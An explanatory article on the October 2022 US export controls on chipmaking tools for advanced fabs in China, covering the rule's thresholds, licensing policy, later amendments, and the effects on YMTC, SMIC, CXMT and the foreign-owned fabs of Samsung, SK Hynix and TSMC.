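# The October 2022 US controls on chipmaking tools for advanced fabs in China

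## What the rule restricted and how a licence was decided

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of chipmaking machines, parts and services to factories in China that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the restrictions as part of a rule that also limited sales of AI chips and supercomputer parts to China. The tool controls affected Chinese chipmakers, foreign chipmakers with factories in China, and the American companies that build the machines.

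A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine lays down a film of metal or insulator (deposition), another projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating (lithography), a third removes the material the pattern leaves exposed (etching), and others measure the result and look for defects (inspection). The fab repeats these steps dozens of times to build up the layers of an advanced chip. Few companies make the machines. Three of them are American. Applied Materials and Lam Research sell mainly deposition and etching tools, and KLA sells inspection tools. ASML in the Netherlands leads in lithography, and Tokyo Electron in Japan competes with the American companies in deposition and etching.

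In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China was using supercomputers and AI built on advanced chips to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. A ban on selling China such chips would achieve little if Chinese fabs could make them instead, and BIS described the ability to make them as itself "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

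BIS also faced a problem of proof, because older controls on Americans who help foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the American knew about the weapons. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian industry and defence, so a supplier often cannot know whether it is helping a weapons programme. BIS therefore based the rule on the kind of chip a fab makes, regardless of who uses it. A fab that makes only phone processors falls under the rule if the processors are advanced enough.

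### The three thresholds

A fab in China counts as advanced if its chips meet any one of three tests.

Logic chips, which do the computing in phones and servers, meet the test if they use a non-planar transistor or come from a production "technology node" of 16/14 nanometres or less. A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current through a silicon channel on and off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the wafer's surface and the gate controls it from above. As channels shrink, a gate on one side controls the current less effectively, and some leaks through when the switch is off. In the FinFET, the most common non-planar design, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate folded over three sides. In a newer design, gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel completely. BIS singled out gate-all-around chips as up to 50% faster than older designs and naturally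 resistant to radiation, which matters in military satellites.

The node is harder to determine because "14nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a length. Node names once corresponded to a real dimension, but neighbouring gates in Intel's 14nm process are about 70nm apart. Chipmakers also choose their own names. TSMC's 16nm and Samsung's 14nm belong to the same generation, which is presumably why the rule uses "16/14". The transistor half of the test is easier to apply because a microscope will show whether a chip has fins. A 22nm FinFET chip meets that half regardless of its node name.

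For DRAM, a computer's working memory, the threshold was a production node of 18nm half-pitch or less. DRAM is a grid of identical cells joined by parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from one line to the same point on the next, and the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. A smaller half-pitch fits more cells into the same area.

For NAND, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, the threshold is 128 layers or more. Modern NAND stacks its cells vertically, and the layer count is the height of the stack. The hard part of adding layers is depositing many even films and then etching narrow holes through all of them, rather than fine lithography. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron specialise in this deposition and etching.

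### Three controls on tools, parts and people

The first control is a list of machines. BIS added an entry numbered 3B090 to the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of sensitive goods, and named eleven kinds of deposition tool in it, along with their specially designed parts. Nearly all of them make the tiny contacts and wires that carry current to transistors. The list includes:

- tools that electroplate cobalt;
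- tools that fill holes with cobalt or tungsten and leave no gap wider than 3nm;
- tools that lay cobalt 10nm thick or less on top of copper or cobalt wires;
- tools that line copper wiring with cobalt or ruthenium;
- atomic layer deposition tools, which build a film a fraction of an atomic layer at a time, for the metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage.

The rule restricted wiring tools because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its second tool rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the smallest metal layers had become a bottleneck for transistor performance. A 3B090 tool needs a licence for any destination in China, including a fab that makes only mature chips (those that fall short of the thresholds). The only exception is for shipments by or to the US government.

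The second control, section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), depends on what the buyer will do with an item. It applies to anything "subject to the EAR", which includes goods of US origin, goods in the United States, and some foreign goods that contain US content or were made using US technology. It has three branches for chipmaking.

- If the seller knows that an item will go into developing or producing chips at an advanced fab in China, any item subject to the EAR needs a licence, down to a screw.
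- If the seller knows the item will go into chip production in China but does not know whether the fab is advanced, only certain items need one: chipmaking and test equipment, materials, software and technology that appear in Category 3 of the control list.
- If the item will help someone in China develop or produce chipmaking equipment or its parts, any item subject to the EAR needs a licence, even if the equipment is for mature chips.

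"Knowledge" here includes having reason to know, and BIS has warned sellers that deliberately avoiding the answer is itself a violation.

The third control, in section 744.6, applies to people rather than goods. A Japanese-made part with no relevant American content is outside the EAR, and section 744.23 does not cover it. But a "US person" (an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or anyone in the United States) needs a licence to ship that part to an advanced fab in China, help arrange the shipment, or service the part there. Parallel provisions cover fabs whose output is unknown, and machines that match the 3B090 descriptions, whatever their destination in China. This control led US toolmakers to pull staff out of Chinese fabs.

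The list entry and section 744.23 took effect on 7 October 2022, the day of release, and the limits on US persons took effect on 12 October. Goods that were already loaded, on the dock or on their way to a port of export on 7 October could still go to China under the old terms if they were exported before 7 November.

### How BIS decides

BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs, meaning that it would refuse a licence unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. It promised case-by-case review for end users in China with headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6, weighing "technology level, customers, and compliance plans". These groups list US allies and partners. A:5 includes South Korea, Japan and most of western Europe, and A:6 includes Taiwan.

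The exception in section 744.23(d), which allowed case-by-case review, covered only the branch for known advanced fabs. In the other two branches, the presumption of denial applied even when the owner was Korean or American.

Suppose a seller in the United States has three products. One is a generic rubber seal, classed EAR99, the label for goods subject to the EAR but not on the control list. Another is a valve specially designed for an ordinary etching machine. It falls under entry 3B991, which covers basic chipmaking equipment that normally goes to China without a licence. The last is a 3B090 deposition tool. None of the buyers is on the Entity List, the separate US list of organisations that need licences because of who they are. Under the October 2022 text, the outcomes were these:

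| Buyer in China | EAR99 seal | 3B991 valve | 3B090 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned fab with 28nm and 14nm lines | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Korean-owned fab making 128-layer NAND | Licence, case-by-case | Licence, case-by-case | Licence, case-by-case |
| Fab whose output the seller does not know | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
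| Chinese-owned fab known to make only planar 28nm chips | No licence | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |

The rule covers the seal in the first row, even though it is for the 28nm line, because the same facility has a 14nm line. The test is whether the item will be used in chip production at a facility that makes advanced chips. The Korean owner needs licences for the same seals. Fabs constantly use up spare parts, so Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC sought standing authorisations instead of applying for a licence for each order.

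The third row is odder because a seller who knows nothing about the fab may ship the seal freely, but the valve is treated more strictly than it would be at a known 128-layer fab owned by a Korean company. The same is true of the 3B090 tool. Its own licensing policy allows case-by-case review for a Korean owner, but BIS stated that the presumption in section 744.23 governs even where another provision is more lenient. In practice, an allied company would tell the supplier what it makes, so the stricter treatment probably mattered most to distributors several steps removed from the fab.

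BIS expected the chipmaking controls to add few licence applications. It estimated 50 more a year for 3B090 items, 25 for the chipmaking provisions of section 744.23 and 5 for the limits on US persons, compared with 1,600 for the computing chips in the same rule. These estimates are a poor guide to the amount of trade affected, because one licence can cover years of shipments and a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

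### What industry objected to, and what BIS changed

BIS cited urgency and put the rule into force before taking comments. It received 43 relevant comments, and in the October 2023 rule it answered the points about tools under 63 headings. It conceded a good deal on the wording of the controls but much less on their purpose.

One commenter pointed out that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and that some patterning techniques can make small features with equipment meant for large ones. Another asked how to calculate a DRAM half-pitch. BIS agreed with both. It combined the three thresholds into a single definition, "advanced-node integrated circuit", and tied node names to a table in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document.

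The tool list had also covered some old machines. A commenter wrote that fabs had used chemical deposition of tungsten for chips at 90nm and above for more than two decades, and that the entry for thin cobalt layers covered equipment in wide use at 65nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the tungsten entry and dropped the cobalt one. In many places it also replaced "capable of" with "designed for", so that a machine's intended use counts for more than what it could be made to do.

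The part of the rule on Chinese toolmaking drew the most criticism. As written in 2022, it covered screws and tubing for even basic equipment. One company that depended on sending parts and technology to China for silicon crystal-growing machines reported that its engineers had been told to stop work and that all its exports were on hold. BIS conceded that the provision was too broad and limited it to items on the control list, which freed EAR99 goods. But it refused to exempt equipment for mature chips, arguing that a Chinese tool industry built on that equipment could eventually supply the advanced fabs and make the other controls pointless. The argument is coherent, but it means that a rule about advanced chips also covers a large part of ordinary chipmaking.

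On other points BIS held its position:

- **Acting alone.** Many commenters warned that foreign customers would "design out" American parts and that foreign toolmakers would take the sales. BIS replied that the security need was too urgent to wait for formal multilateral agreement, and promised licensing that took account of foreign substitutes.
- **NAND.** A commenter saw no security case for controlling memory that anyone can buy. BIS answered that it had set the bar at 128 layers to separate commonly available chips from the ones that worried it. That does not quite meet the objection, which was that even the better chips are on open sale.
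- **A list of fabs.** Several companies asked BIS to name the advanced fabs, since two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS said it shared the preference for naming entities where possible, but that any list would be incomplete and sellers would still have to check for themselves.
- **Unknown fabs.** BIS acknowledged that this branch was hard to comply with and kept it. A distributor that cannot tell which of its Category 3 goods will end up in Chinese chip production needs a licence for all of them. Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities, BIS added, would feel the rule less.

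One commenter wanted the rule to be stricter, arguing that Chinese fabs might resell whole production lines to military suppliers. BIS replied that such transfers already needed its authorisation.

The October 2023 rule, most of which took effect on 17 November, widened the controls. It abolished entry 3B090 and moved most of its contents into two older entries, 3B001 and 3B002. It also added new controls to those entries, covering etching, annealing and cleaning equipment, some lithography machines, and tools for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The licence requirement now covered Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes as well as mainland China.

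For allied owners, BIS replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of approval, provided that no company headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country held a majority stake. It also extended the exception to every branch of section 744.23. That closed the gap in the example above. In the preamble, BIS also described a presumption of approval where a foreign-made item outside US jurisdiction does the same job. The rule excluded Americans working for companies from allied countries from most of the limits on US persons.

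### One building or two

The 14nm line in the example affects the 28nm line only if both are in the same "facility". In October 2023 BIS explained that this means a building where production takes place. The control therefore covers a research fab that makes advanced chips in small numbers, but not a design office. A company could keep getting supplies for its 28nm line by housing that line in a separate building.

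The next amendment, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addressed buildings that are separate only on paper. Sellers were to treat it as a warning sign if a customer's building is physically connected to one that produces advanced chips. The two count as one facility unless the exporter can show that the building it supplies does not produce such chips, normally by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The rule also extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made tools, in some cases because of a single chip inside the machine, with exemptions for countries that have their own controls.

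### The new DRAM test

Half-pitch turned out to be a poor measure of advanced memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that a chipmaker could raise density without changing the half-pitch, either by using a more compact cell or by stacking chips. Companies use stacking to make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in AI systems, and the half-pitch test did not cover it. BIS replaced half-pitch with two alternative criteria: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

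Six weeks later, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened both thresholds to cover more chips, setting them at a cell size of 0.0026 square micrometres and a density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The December thresholds came from the industry roadmap's figures for 18nm DRAM. In a standard layout, a cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. But the roadmap describes a theoretical chip. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the DRAM that manufacturers actually produced at that node had larger cells and lower density, so the December thresholds did not cover some of it. By the same formula, the new cell size corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21nm. BIS stated that the change brought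 in DRAM fabs that the December definition had left out.

Barring a later amendment, the January 2025 text supplies the thresholds for late 2026. A fab in China is advanced if it produces any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or from a 16/14nm node or below;
- NAND with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM with a cell area under 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die (the vertical wires that connect stacked chips).

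## Chinese-owned fabs: YMTC, SMIC and CXMT

By October 2022, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned company in Wuhan and China's leading maker of NAND memory, had already passed the controls' threshold of 128 layers. It had announced a 128-layer chip in 2020, and in November 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, reported finding a 232-layer YMTC chip in a drive on sale in China. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading maker of logic chips, makes chips designed by other companies. It had been producing 14nm FinFET chips since 2019, and in July 2022 TechInsights identified a 7nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine.

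ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei, was the exception because its main DRAM product, at 19nm, fell just outside the 18nm threshold. The rule was a greater threat to the 17nm product CXMT was preparing.

### YMTC from October to December 2022

On the day it issued the tool rule, BIS also put YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on its Unverified List. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) explains that the list is for foreign buyers whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm because they could not complete an inspection. It is milder than the Entity List. A supplier may still ship goods that need no licence, but must first get a signed statement from the buyer and cannot use the usual licence exceptions. In the same document, BIS made a foreign government's sustained refusal to allow inspections a possible ground for adding an organisation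 to the Entity List. Freifeld and Alper (2022), in *U.S. adds China's YMTC and 30 other firms to 'unverified' trade list*, reported that a 60-day clock towards tougher penalties had started.

The limits on US persons hurt YMTC sooner. On 12 October, the day they took effect, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC, paused the installation of new ones and begun withdrawing their staff. Toolmakers keep engineers at large fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. A new tool also needs weeks or months of tuning before it makes good wafers, so one that arrives without these engineers may be of little use for some time.

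BIS added YMTC to the Entity List on 16 December, along with its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage Electronic. The stated ground was a risk that the three companies would divert goods to others on the Entity List, including Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) states that BIS listed YMTC "for reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check", although the timing, 70 days after the company's Unverified List entry, could suggest that it was listed because the deadline for a check had passed.

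Diversion normally means passing US goods to someone who could not have bought them directly. In YMTC's case the goods could have been its own chips, because since 2020 the US has required a licence to sell foreign chips made with American tools to Huawei. The notice describes no diversion, but the legal standard required only a "significant risk" of it. TechInsights found the 232-layer chip in a drive carrying a Hikvision storage brand. Selling the chip for that drive was probably legal, because the restrictions on Hikvision did not cover chips made in China on American machines.

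The notice covered 36 organisations in all. Several others matter to the chip industry:

- BIS listed 21 organisations connected with AI chips, among them the chip designer Cambricon and its subsidiaries, for acquiring US goods to support China's military modernisation. It also applied a rule that can require a foreign factory to get a licence before making chips for them.
- Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography toolmaker, and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center went on the list on the same military ground.
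- PXW Semiconductor, a chip manufacturer, went on for a risk of diversion to a listed company that the notice does not name.

All of them, like YMTC, face a presumption of denial on license applications for every item subject to the EAR. BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to YMTC.

### What a listing adds to the end-use control

YMTC's fab already needed a licence for a rubber seal, so the listing can look redundant. The difference is that the end-use control follows a building and what it makes, while the Entity List follows a company. A supplier to a listed company needs a licence whenever that company is the buyer, the recipient or a middleman, whatever the item is for. At the end of 2022 the two controls combined as follows:

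| Sale | Unlisted Chinese chipmaker | YMTC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber seal for a building that makes advanced chips | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Rubber seal for a separate building that makes only mature chips | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case-by-case |
| Ordinary laptop for the sales office | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case-by-case |
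| Japanese part outside the EAR, sold by a Japanese company without US persons | No licence | No licence | No licence |

So YMTC could not avoid the restrictions by making older products in a separate building, and a supplier could not excuse a sale by saying it didn't know how many layers the fab's chips had. A listing is also hard to undo, because the committee of US agencies that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

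SMIC's more lenient terms date from December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's military-civil fusion policy and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military companies. It set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. Few machines meet that test. Extreme ultraviolet lithography tools do, but an etching machine that works at 7nm usually works at 14nm too. Reuters reported in 2021 that BIS had approved about $42 billion of licences for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

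A Commerce official told reporters at the time that SMIC mostly made older chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach 10nm (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). The Bitcoin chip appeared 19 months later. The official may well have been right about the tools, but the policy was weak because it assumed BIS could separate tools for 10nm from tools for everything else. The October 2022 rule largely dropped that assumption by controlling any item for an advanced fab.

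Unlike YMTC and SMIC, CXMT appears never to have been added to the Entity List. BIS left it out in December 2024, when it added about 140 organisations. The Pentagon added CXMT to its own list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 and kept it there in June 2026, but that list restricts defence contracting and creates no export licence requirement. CXMT has sued, and Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* describes its complaint that the Pentagon published a notice of CXMT's removal from the list in February 2026 and withdrew it the same day. How the export controls apply to CXMT therefore still depends on what each of its buildings makes.

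One weakness of restricting companies by name is that a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary, which did not automatically inherit its parent's restrictions. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. About six weeks later, on 10 November, it suspended the rule for a year, and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the trade truce between the US and China.

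The suspension matters more for subsidiaries that run mature lines or buy equipment for the group than for advanced fabs, which are subject to the end-use control regardless of who owns them.

### What the three companies have made since

YMTC stayed in the market for 3D NAND, although the market-research firm TrendForce predicted after the listing that it might leave by 2024. In early 2025 TechInsights found a new YMTC chip in a consumer drive. The chip had 294 layers, including some that store no data. SK Hynix, which led the industry in layer count, had recently started producing chips with 321. YMTC builds the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two together, which lets it improve each part separately.

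SCMP reported estimates that YMTC had 5 to 6% of the world NAND market when BIS listed it. By April 2026, AI demand was causing a memory shortage, and the news site index.vn was reporting that YMTC and CXMT had begun their largest expansions ever.

SMIC's progress is easiest to follow through Huawei's phones. TechInsights found a 7nm SMIC processor in the Mate 60 Pro in September 2023, and in December 2025 it found one made on SMIC's newer N+3 process in the Mate 80 series. TechInsights judged N+3 a real advance on 7nm but much less dense than the 5nm processes that TSMC and Samsung brought into production in 2020. Index.vn and others report that Chinese fabs are expanding "5nm" capacity, but that capacity may not match the density of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

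SMIC makes advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy. It uses immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which project the pattern through a thin layer of water and can print roughly 28nm-class features in one exposure. For finer features, the fab splits a layer into several patterns and prints them in turn. Each extra exposure adds cost and can land slightly out of place, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

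The best public figure for yield comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. This is less bad than it sounds, because AI chips are very large and so more likely to contain a defect. If a production line left random defects at an average of 0.15 per square centimetre, 86% (e^(−0.15)) of its one-square-centimetre phone processors would have none, compared with about 41% (e^(−0.9)) of its six-square-centimetre AI chips.

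CXMT also crossed its threshold. TechInsights examined its DDR5 memory in January 2025, classed the process as 16nm, and measured a density of 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. That is below BIS's December 2024 density threshold but above the January 2025 one, so CXMT's best product met the density test only under the later threshold. CXMT has still kept growing. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026), and its shares rose 470% on their Shanghai debut in July 2026.

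High-bandwidth memory is the harder product to make for AI chips. Reuters reported in 2024 that CXMT had developed samples, and the US banned sales of such memory to China that December. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Bloomberg reported the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the processors in 2026. If both figures held, Huawei would need stockpiled foreign memory for at least half its output, and memory would limit Chinese AI chip production that year before SMIC's production of logic chips did. But the figures are a forecast and a plan, not counts of finished chips.

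Huawei's earlier output is a poor guide to what SMIC can produce, because many of Huawei's Ascend processors contain chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. Huawei obtained these chips through intermediaries, more than two million of them by one estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### Where the tools came from

SMIC's Bitcoin chip and YMTC's 232-layer design both predate October 2022, so both companies already had the machines to make advanced chips in at least small numbers. They then bought more while they could. In early 2023, *Tech war* (Pan, *South China Morning Post*) reported that Chinese chipmakers were scrambling for equipment and spare parts before Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules. Fortune (2025) described the same rush and said it helped toolmakers' sales at first.

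How much they stockpiled is much less clear. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) refers to a "substantial stockpile" of older DUV machines, but its source is a Wall Street trader identified only as Larry, who gives no number. Stockpiled parts can keep a 2022 production line running for some time before they run out, but they do not explain record expansions in 2026.

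An immersion scanner that prints a 28nm chip in one exposure can print a 7nm one in several, so a fab can honestly buy it for mature chips and later use it for advanced ones. SemiAnalysis described two neighbouring buildings joined by an enclosed bridge for carrying wafers. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic, while the other claimed to run only older processes and could import tools freely. The case that the second building's tools were used for advanced chips is circumstantial, since nobody has published evidence of wafers crossing the bridge. BIS made connected buildings a warning sign in 2024, and it later penalised Applied Materials over shipments to SMIC.

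**Foreign tools** look like the largest source by spending. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, or the second-largest with SMIC and CXMT included. The estimate does not separate American machines from Dutch and Japanese ones. Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can also replace many American parts with European or Japanese ones, according to an industry source in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, aims to close this gap by aligning allied countries' controls with American ones.

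**Domestic tools.** Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Chinese suppliers now often match foreign ones in cleaning, etching and deposition, but lag in lithography and sell no EUV machines. Industry sources quoted by index.vn were less positive, saying that domestic versions of nearly every tool exist but do not yet match foreign ones in durability or performance. On either account, YMTC is better placed than SMIC to use domestic tools, because NAND depends less on lithography than SMIC's logic chips do.

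### The immersion machine of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two unnamed people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. According to the report, the company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and its first customers would be SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong. The next day, Reuters's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, citing a single source. The company had absorbed engineering teams from SMEE and from an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

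Most of the coverage that followed, including China Daily's, repeats these two reports and so adds little evidence. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) went further, reporting on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them for 28nm production.

ASML's shares fell by more than 7%. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not have immersion machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for that forecast. The news is some evidence against the forecast, but five machines under test are not commercial scale, given that ASML sells more than a hundred immersion systems a year. Potkin's source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts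 at JP Morgan pointed out that a fab needs a scanner to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) put the first viable Chinese scanner for 7nm at 2038, and noted that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist, the light-sensitive coating such machines print on.

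In November 2026 SMEE showed new lithography systems and claimed that over 90% of the key components in those for making wafers were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage is weak evidence of how well the machines print. They also arrived too late to have made the Huawei phone chips of 2023 and 2025.

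### Slower chips or faster self-reliance

The evidence that the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking is strongest for SMIC. At the end of 2025 its best process was still less dense than one TSMC had introduced five years earlier, and its yields on large chips were low. It is hard to tell how much each control contributed. Much of the gap is due to China's lack of EUV machines, which the Dutch government had been withholding since 2019. The October 2022 rule made it harder to service and expand SMIC's existing lines, but nobody has measured that effect separately. Losing American engineers hurt YMTC immediately, but within about two years its layer count was near the best in the world.

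Some argue that the controls backfired by giving Chinese fabs a reason to buy from local toolmakers. A faulty machine can ruin many wafers, so before 2022 a Chinese fab had little reason to risk an unproven local supplier when it could buy from Lam or Applied Materials. After the controls, local toolmakers got the time on production lines that they had lacked, which let them find and fix their tools' faults. YMTC is the best example of a chipmaker that kept advancing after American support stopped, and Chinese suppliers have improved most in the etching and deposition tools it needs most.

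This argument is persuasive about the direction of change but easy to overstate. Beijing was funding self-sufficiency long before the controls: SMEE dates from 2002 and the national chip investment fund from 2014. The two sides are also partly measuring different effects, since a policy can hold back the chips China makes today while improving the tools it will have in ten years. Chinese fabs' purchases suggest that Chinese tools still need to improve. In the first half of 2026, China still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales, and Potkin reported that Chinese chipmakers were still buying heavily from the company wherever the rules allowed.

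## Foreign-owned fabs in China: Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

The thresholds depend on what a fab makes, so they also covered four large plants owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory company, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's leading maker of logic chips designed by other firms, has a fab in Nanjing.

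The Korean companies depend on their Chinese plants far more than TSMC does. *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (Kwon, 2026) puts Xi'an's share of Samsung's NAND output at about 40%. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026) gives TrendForce estimates that China accounted for 40 to 45% of SK Hynix's NAND and 35 to 40% of its DRAM in 2025. SK Hynix has one NAND plant in China, in Dalian, and one DRAM plant, in Wuxi, so these are in effect the two plants' shares. Taiwan's economy ministry put Nanjing at about 3% of TSMC's capacity in 2025.

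| Plant | Product | Share of owner's output | Threshold it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND, about 200 layers | About 40% of NAND | 128 layers |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND, 192 layers | 40–45% of NAND | 128 layers |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM, finer than 18nm | 35–40% of DRAM | 18nm half-pitch |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic, 28nm and 16nm FinFET | About 3% of capacity | Non-planar transistors, 16/14nm |

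### From one-year authorisations to VEU status

Within a week of issuing the rule, BIS gave the three companies the standing authorisations they wanted. On 12 October 2022 SK Hynix announced that it could bring equipment into its Chinese plants for a year without further licences. Samsung received the same terms, and on 13 October TSMC disclosed a one-year authorisation for its Nanjing fab. Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes the Korean authorisations as a waiver for certain controlled chip equipment.

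As the one-year authorisations neared expiry, BIS gave the Korean companies longer-term permission through its Validated End User (VEU) programme, which lets approved factories receive specified goods without their suppliers applying for licences. The programme dates from 2007, and had included SK Hynix's Wuxi fab since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an fab since 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) widened their lists of permitted goods to everything subject to the EAR that they needed to make NAND at Xi'an and DRAM at Wuxi, except EUV lithography equipment and its parts. The change took effect on 17 October 2023 and had no end date. It also lifted the limits on US persons for the two plants, so American engineers could keep servicing their machines.

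The EUV exception did not affect Samsung's NAND plant at Xi'an, because NAND does not need EUV. SK Hynix, however, uses EUV to make its newer DRAM. Korean newspapers reported in 2024 that the company planned to process wafers at Wuxi, send them to Korea for the EUV step and bring them back to finish.

A factory with VEU status must use the goods only for civil purposes, get US approval of its customers in advance, protect the technology, and accept reporting and review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023).

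SK Hynix bought its Dalian plant from Intel in two stages, taking it over in late 2021 and completing the purchase in March 2025. The plant's VEU listing stayed in Intel's name throughout. BIS extended TSMC's authorisation in October 2023, and TSMC announced in May 2024 that its Nanjing fab also had VEU status.

### Revocation and the annual licences

On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was closing what it called a "Biden-era loophole". Under the new policy, set out in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS would license what the companies needed to operate their existing fabs, but not what they needed to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

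The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's Xi'an fab, SK Hynix's Wuxi fab and "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)" from the validated end-user list, effective 31 December 2025. BIS did not name TSMC, but the company announced that its Nanjing fab would lose its status on the same date, according to *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

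BIS expected the revocation to bring in 1,000 more licence applications a year. In 2022 it had expected 80 a year from all the chipmaking controls together. The difference gives some idea of how much trade the authorisations had kept out of the licensing system. BIS estimated the extra work at 495 hours a year, but that covers only the half hour it takes to fill in each form. For a fab waiting for a part, the time BIS takes to decide matters more.

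Most of those applications were probably never submitted, because Washington replaced VEU status with an annual licence for each company. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported on 30 December 2025, the day before the old status lapsed, that both Korean companies had their licences for 2026. TSMC confirmed its own licence a day later, and Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, quoted the company's statement that suppliers could ship controlled items to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses".

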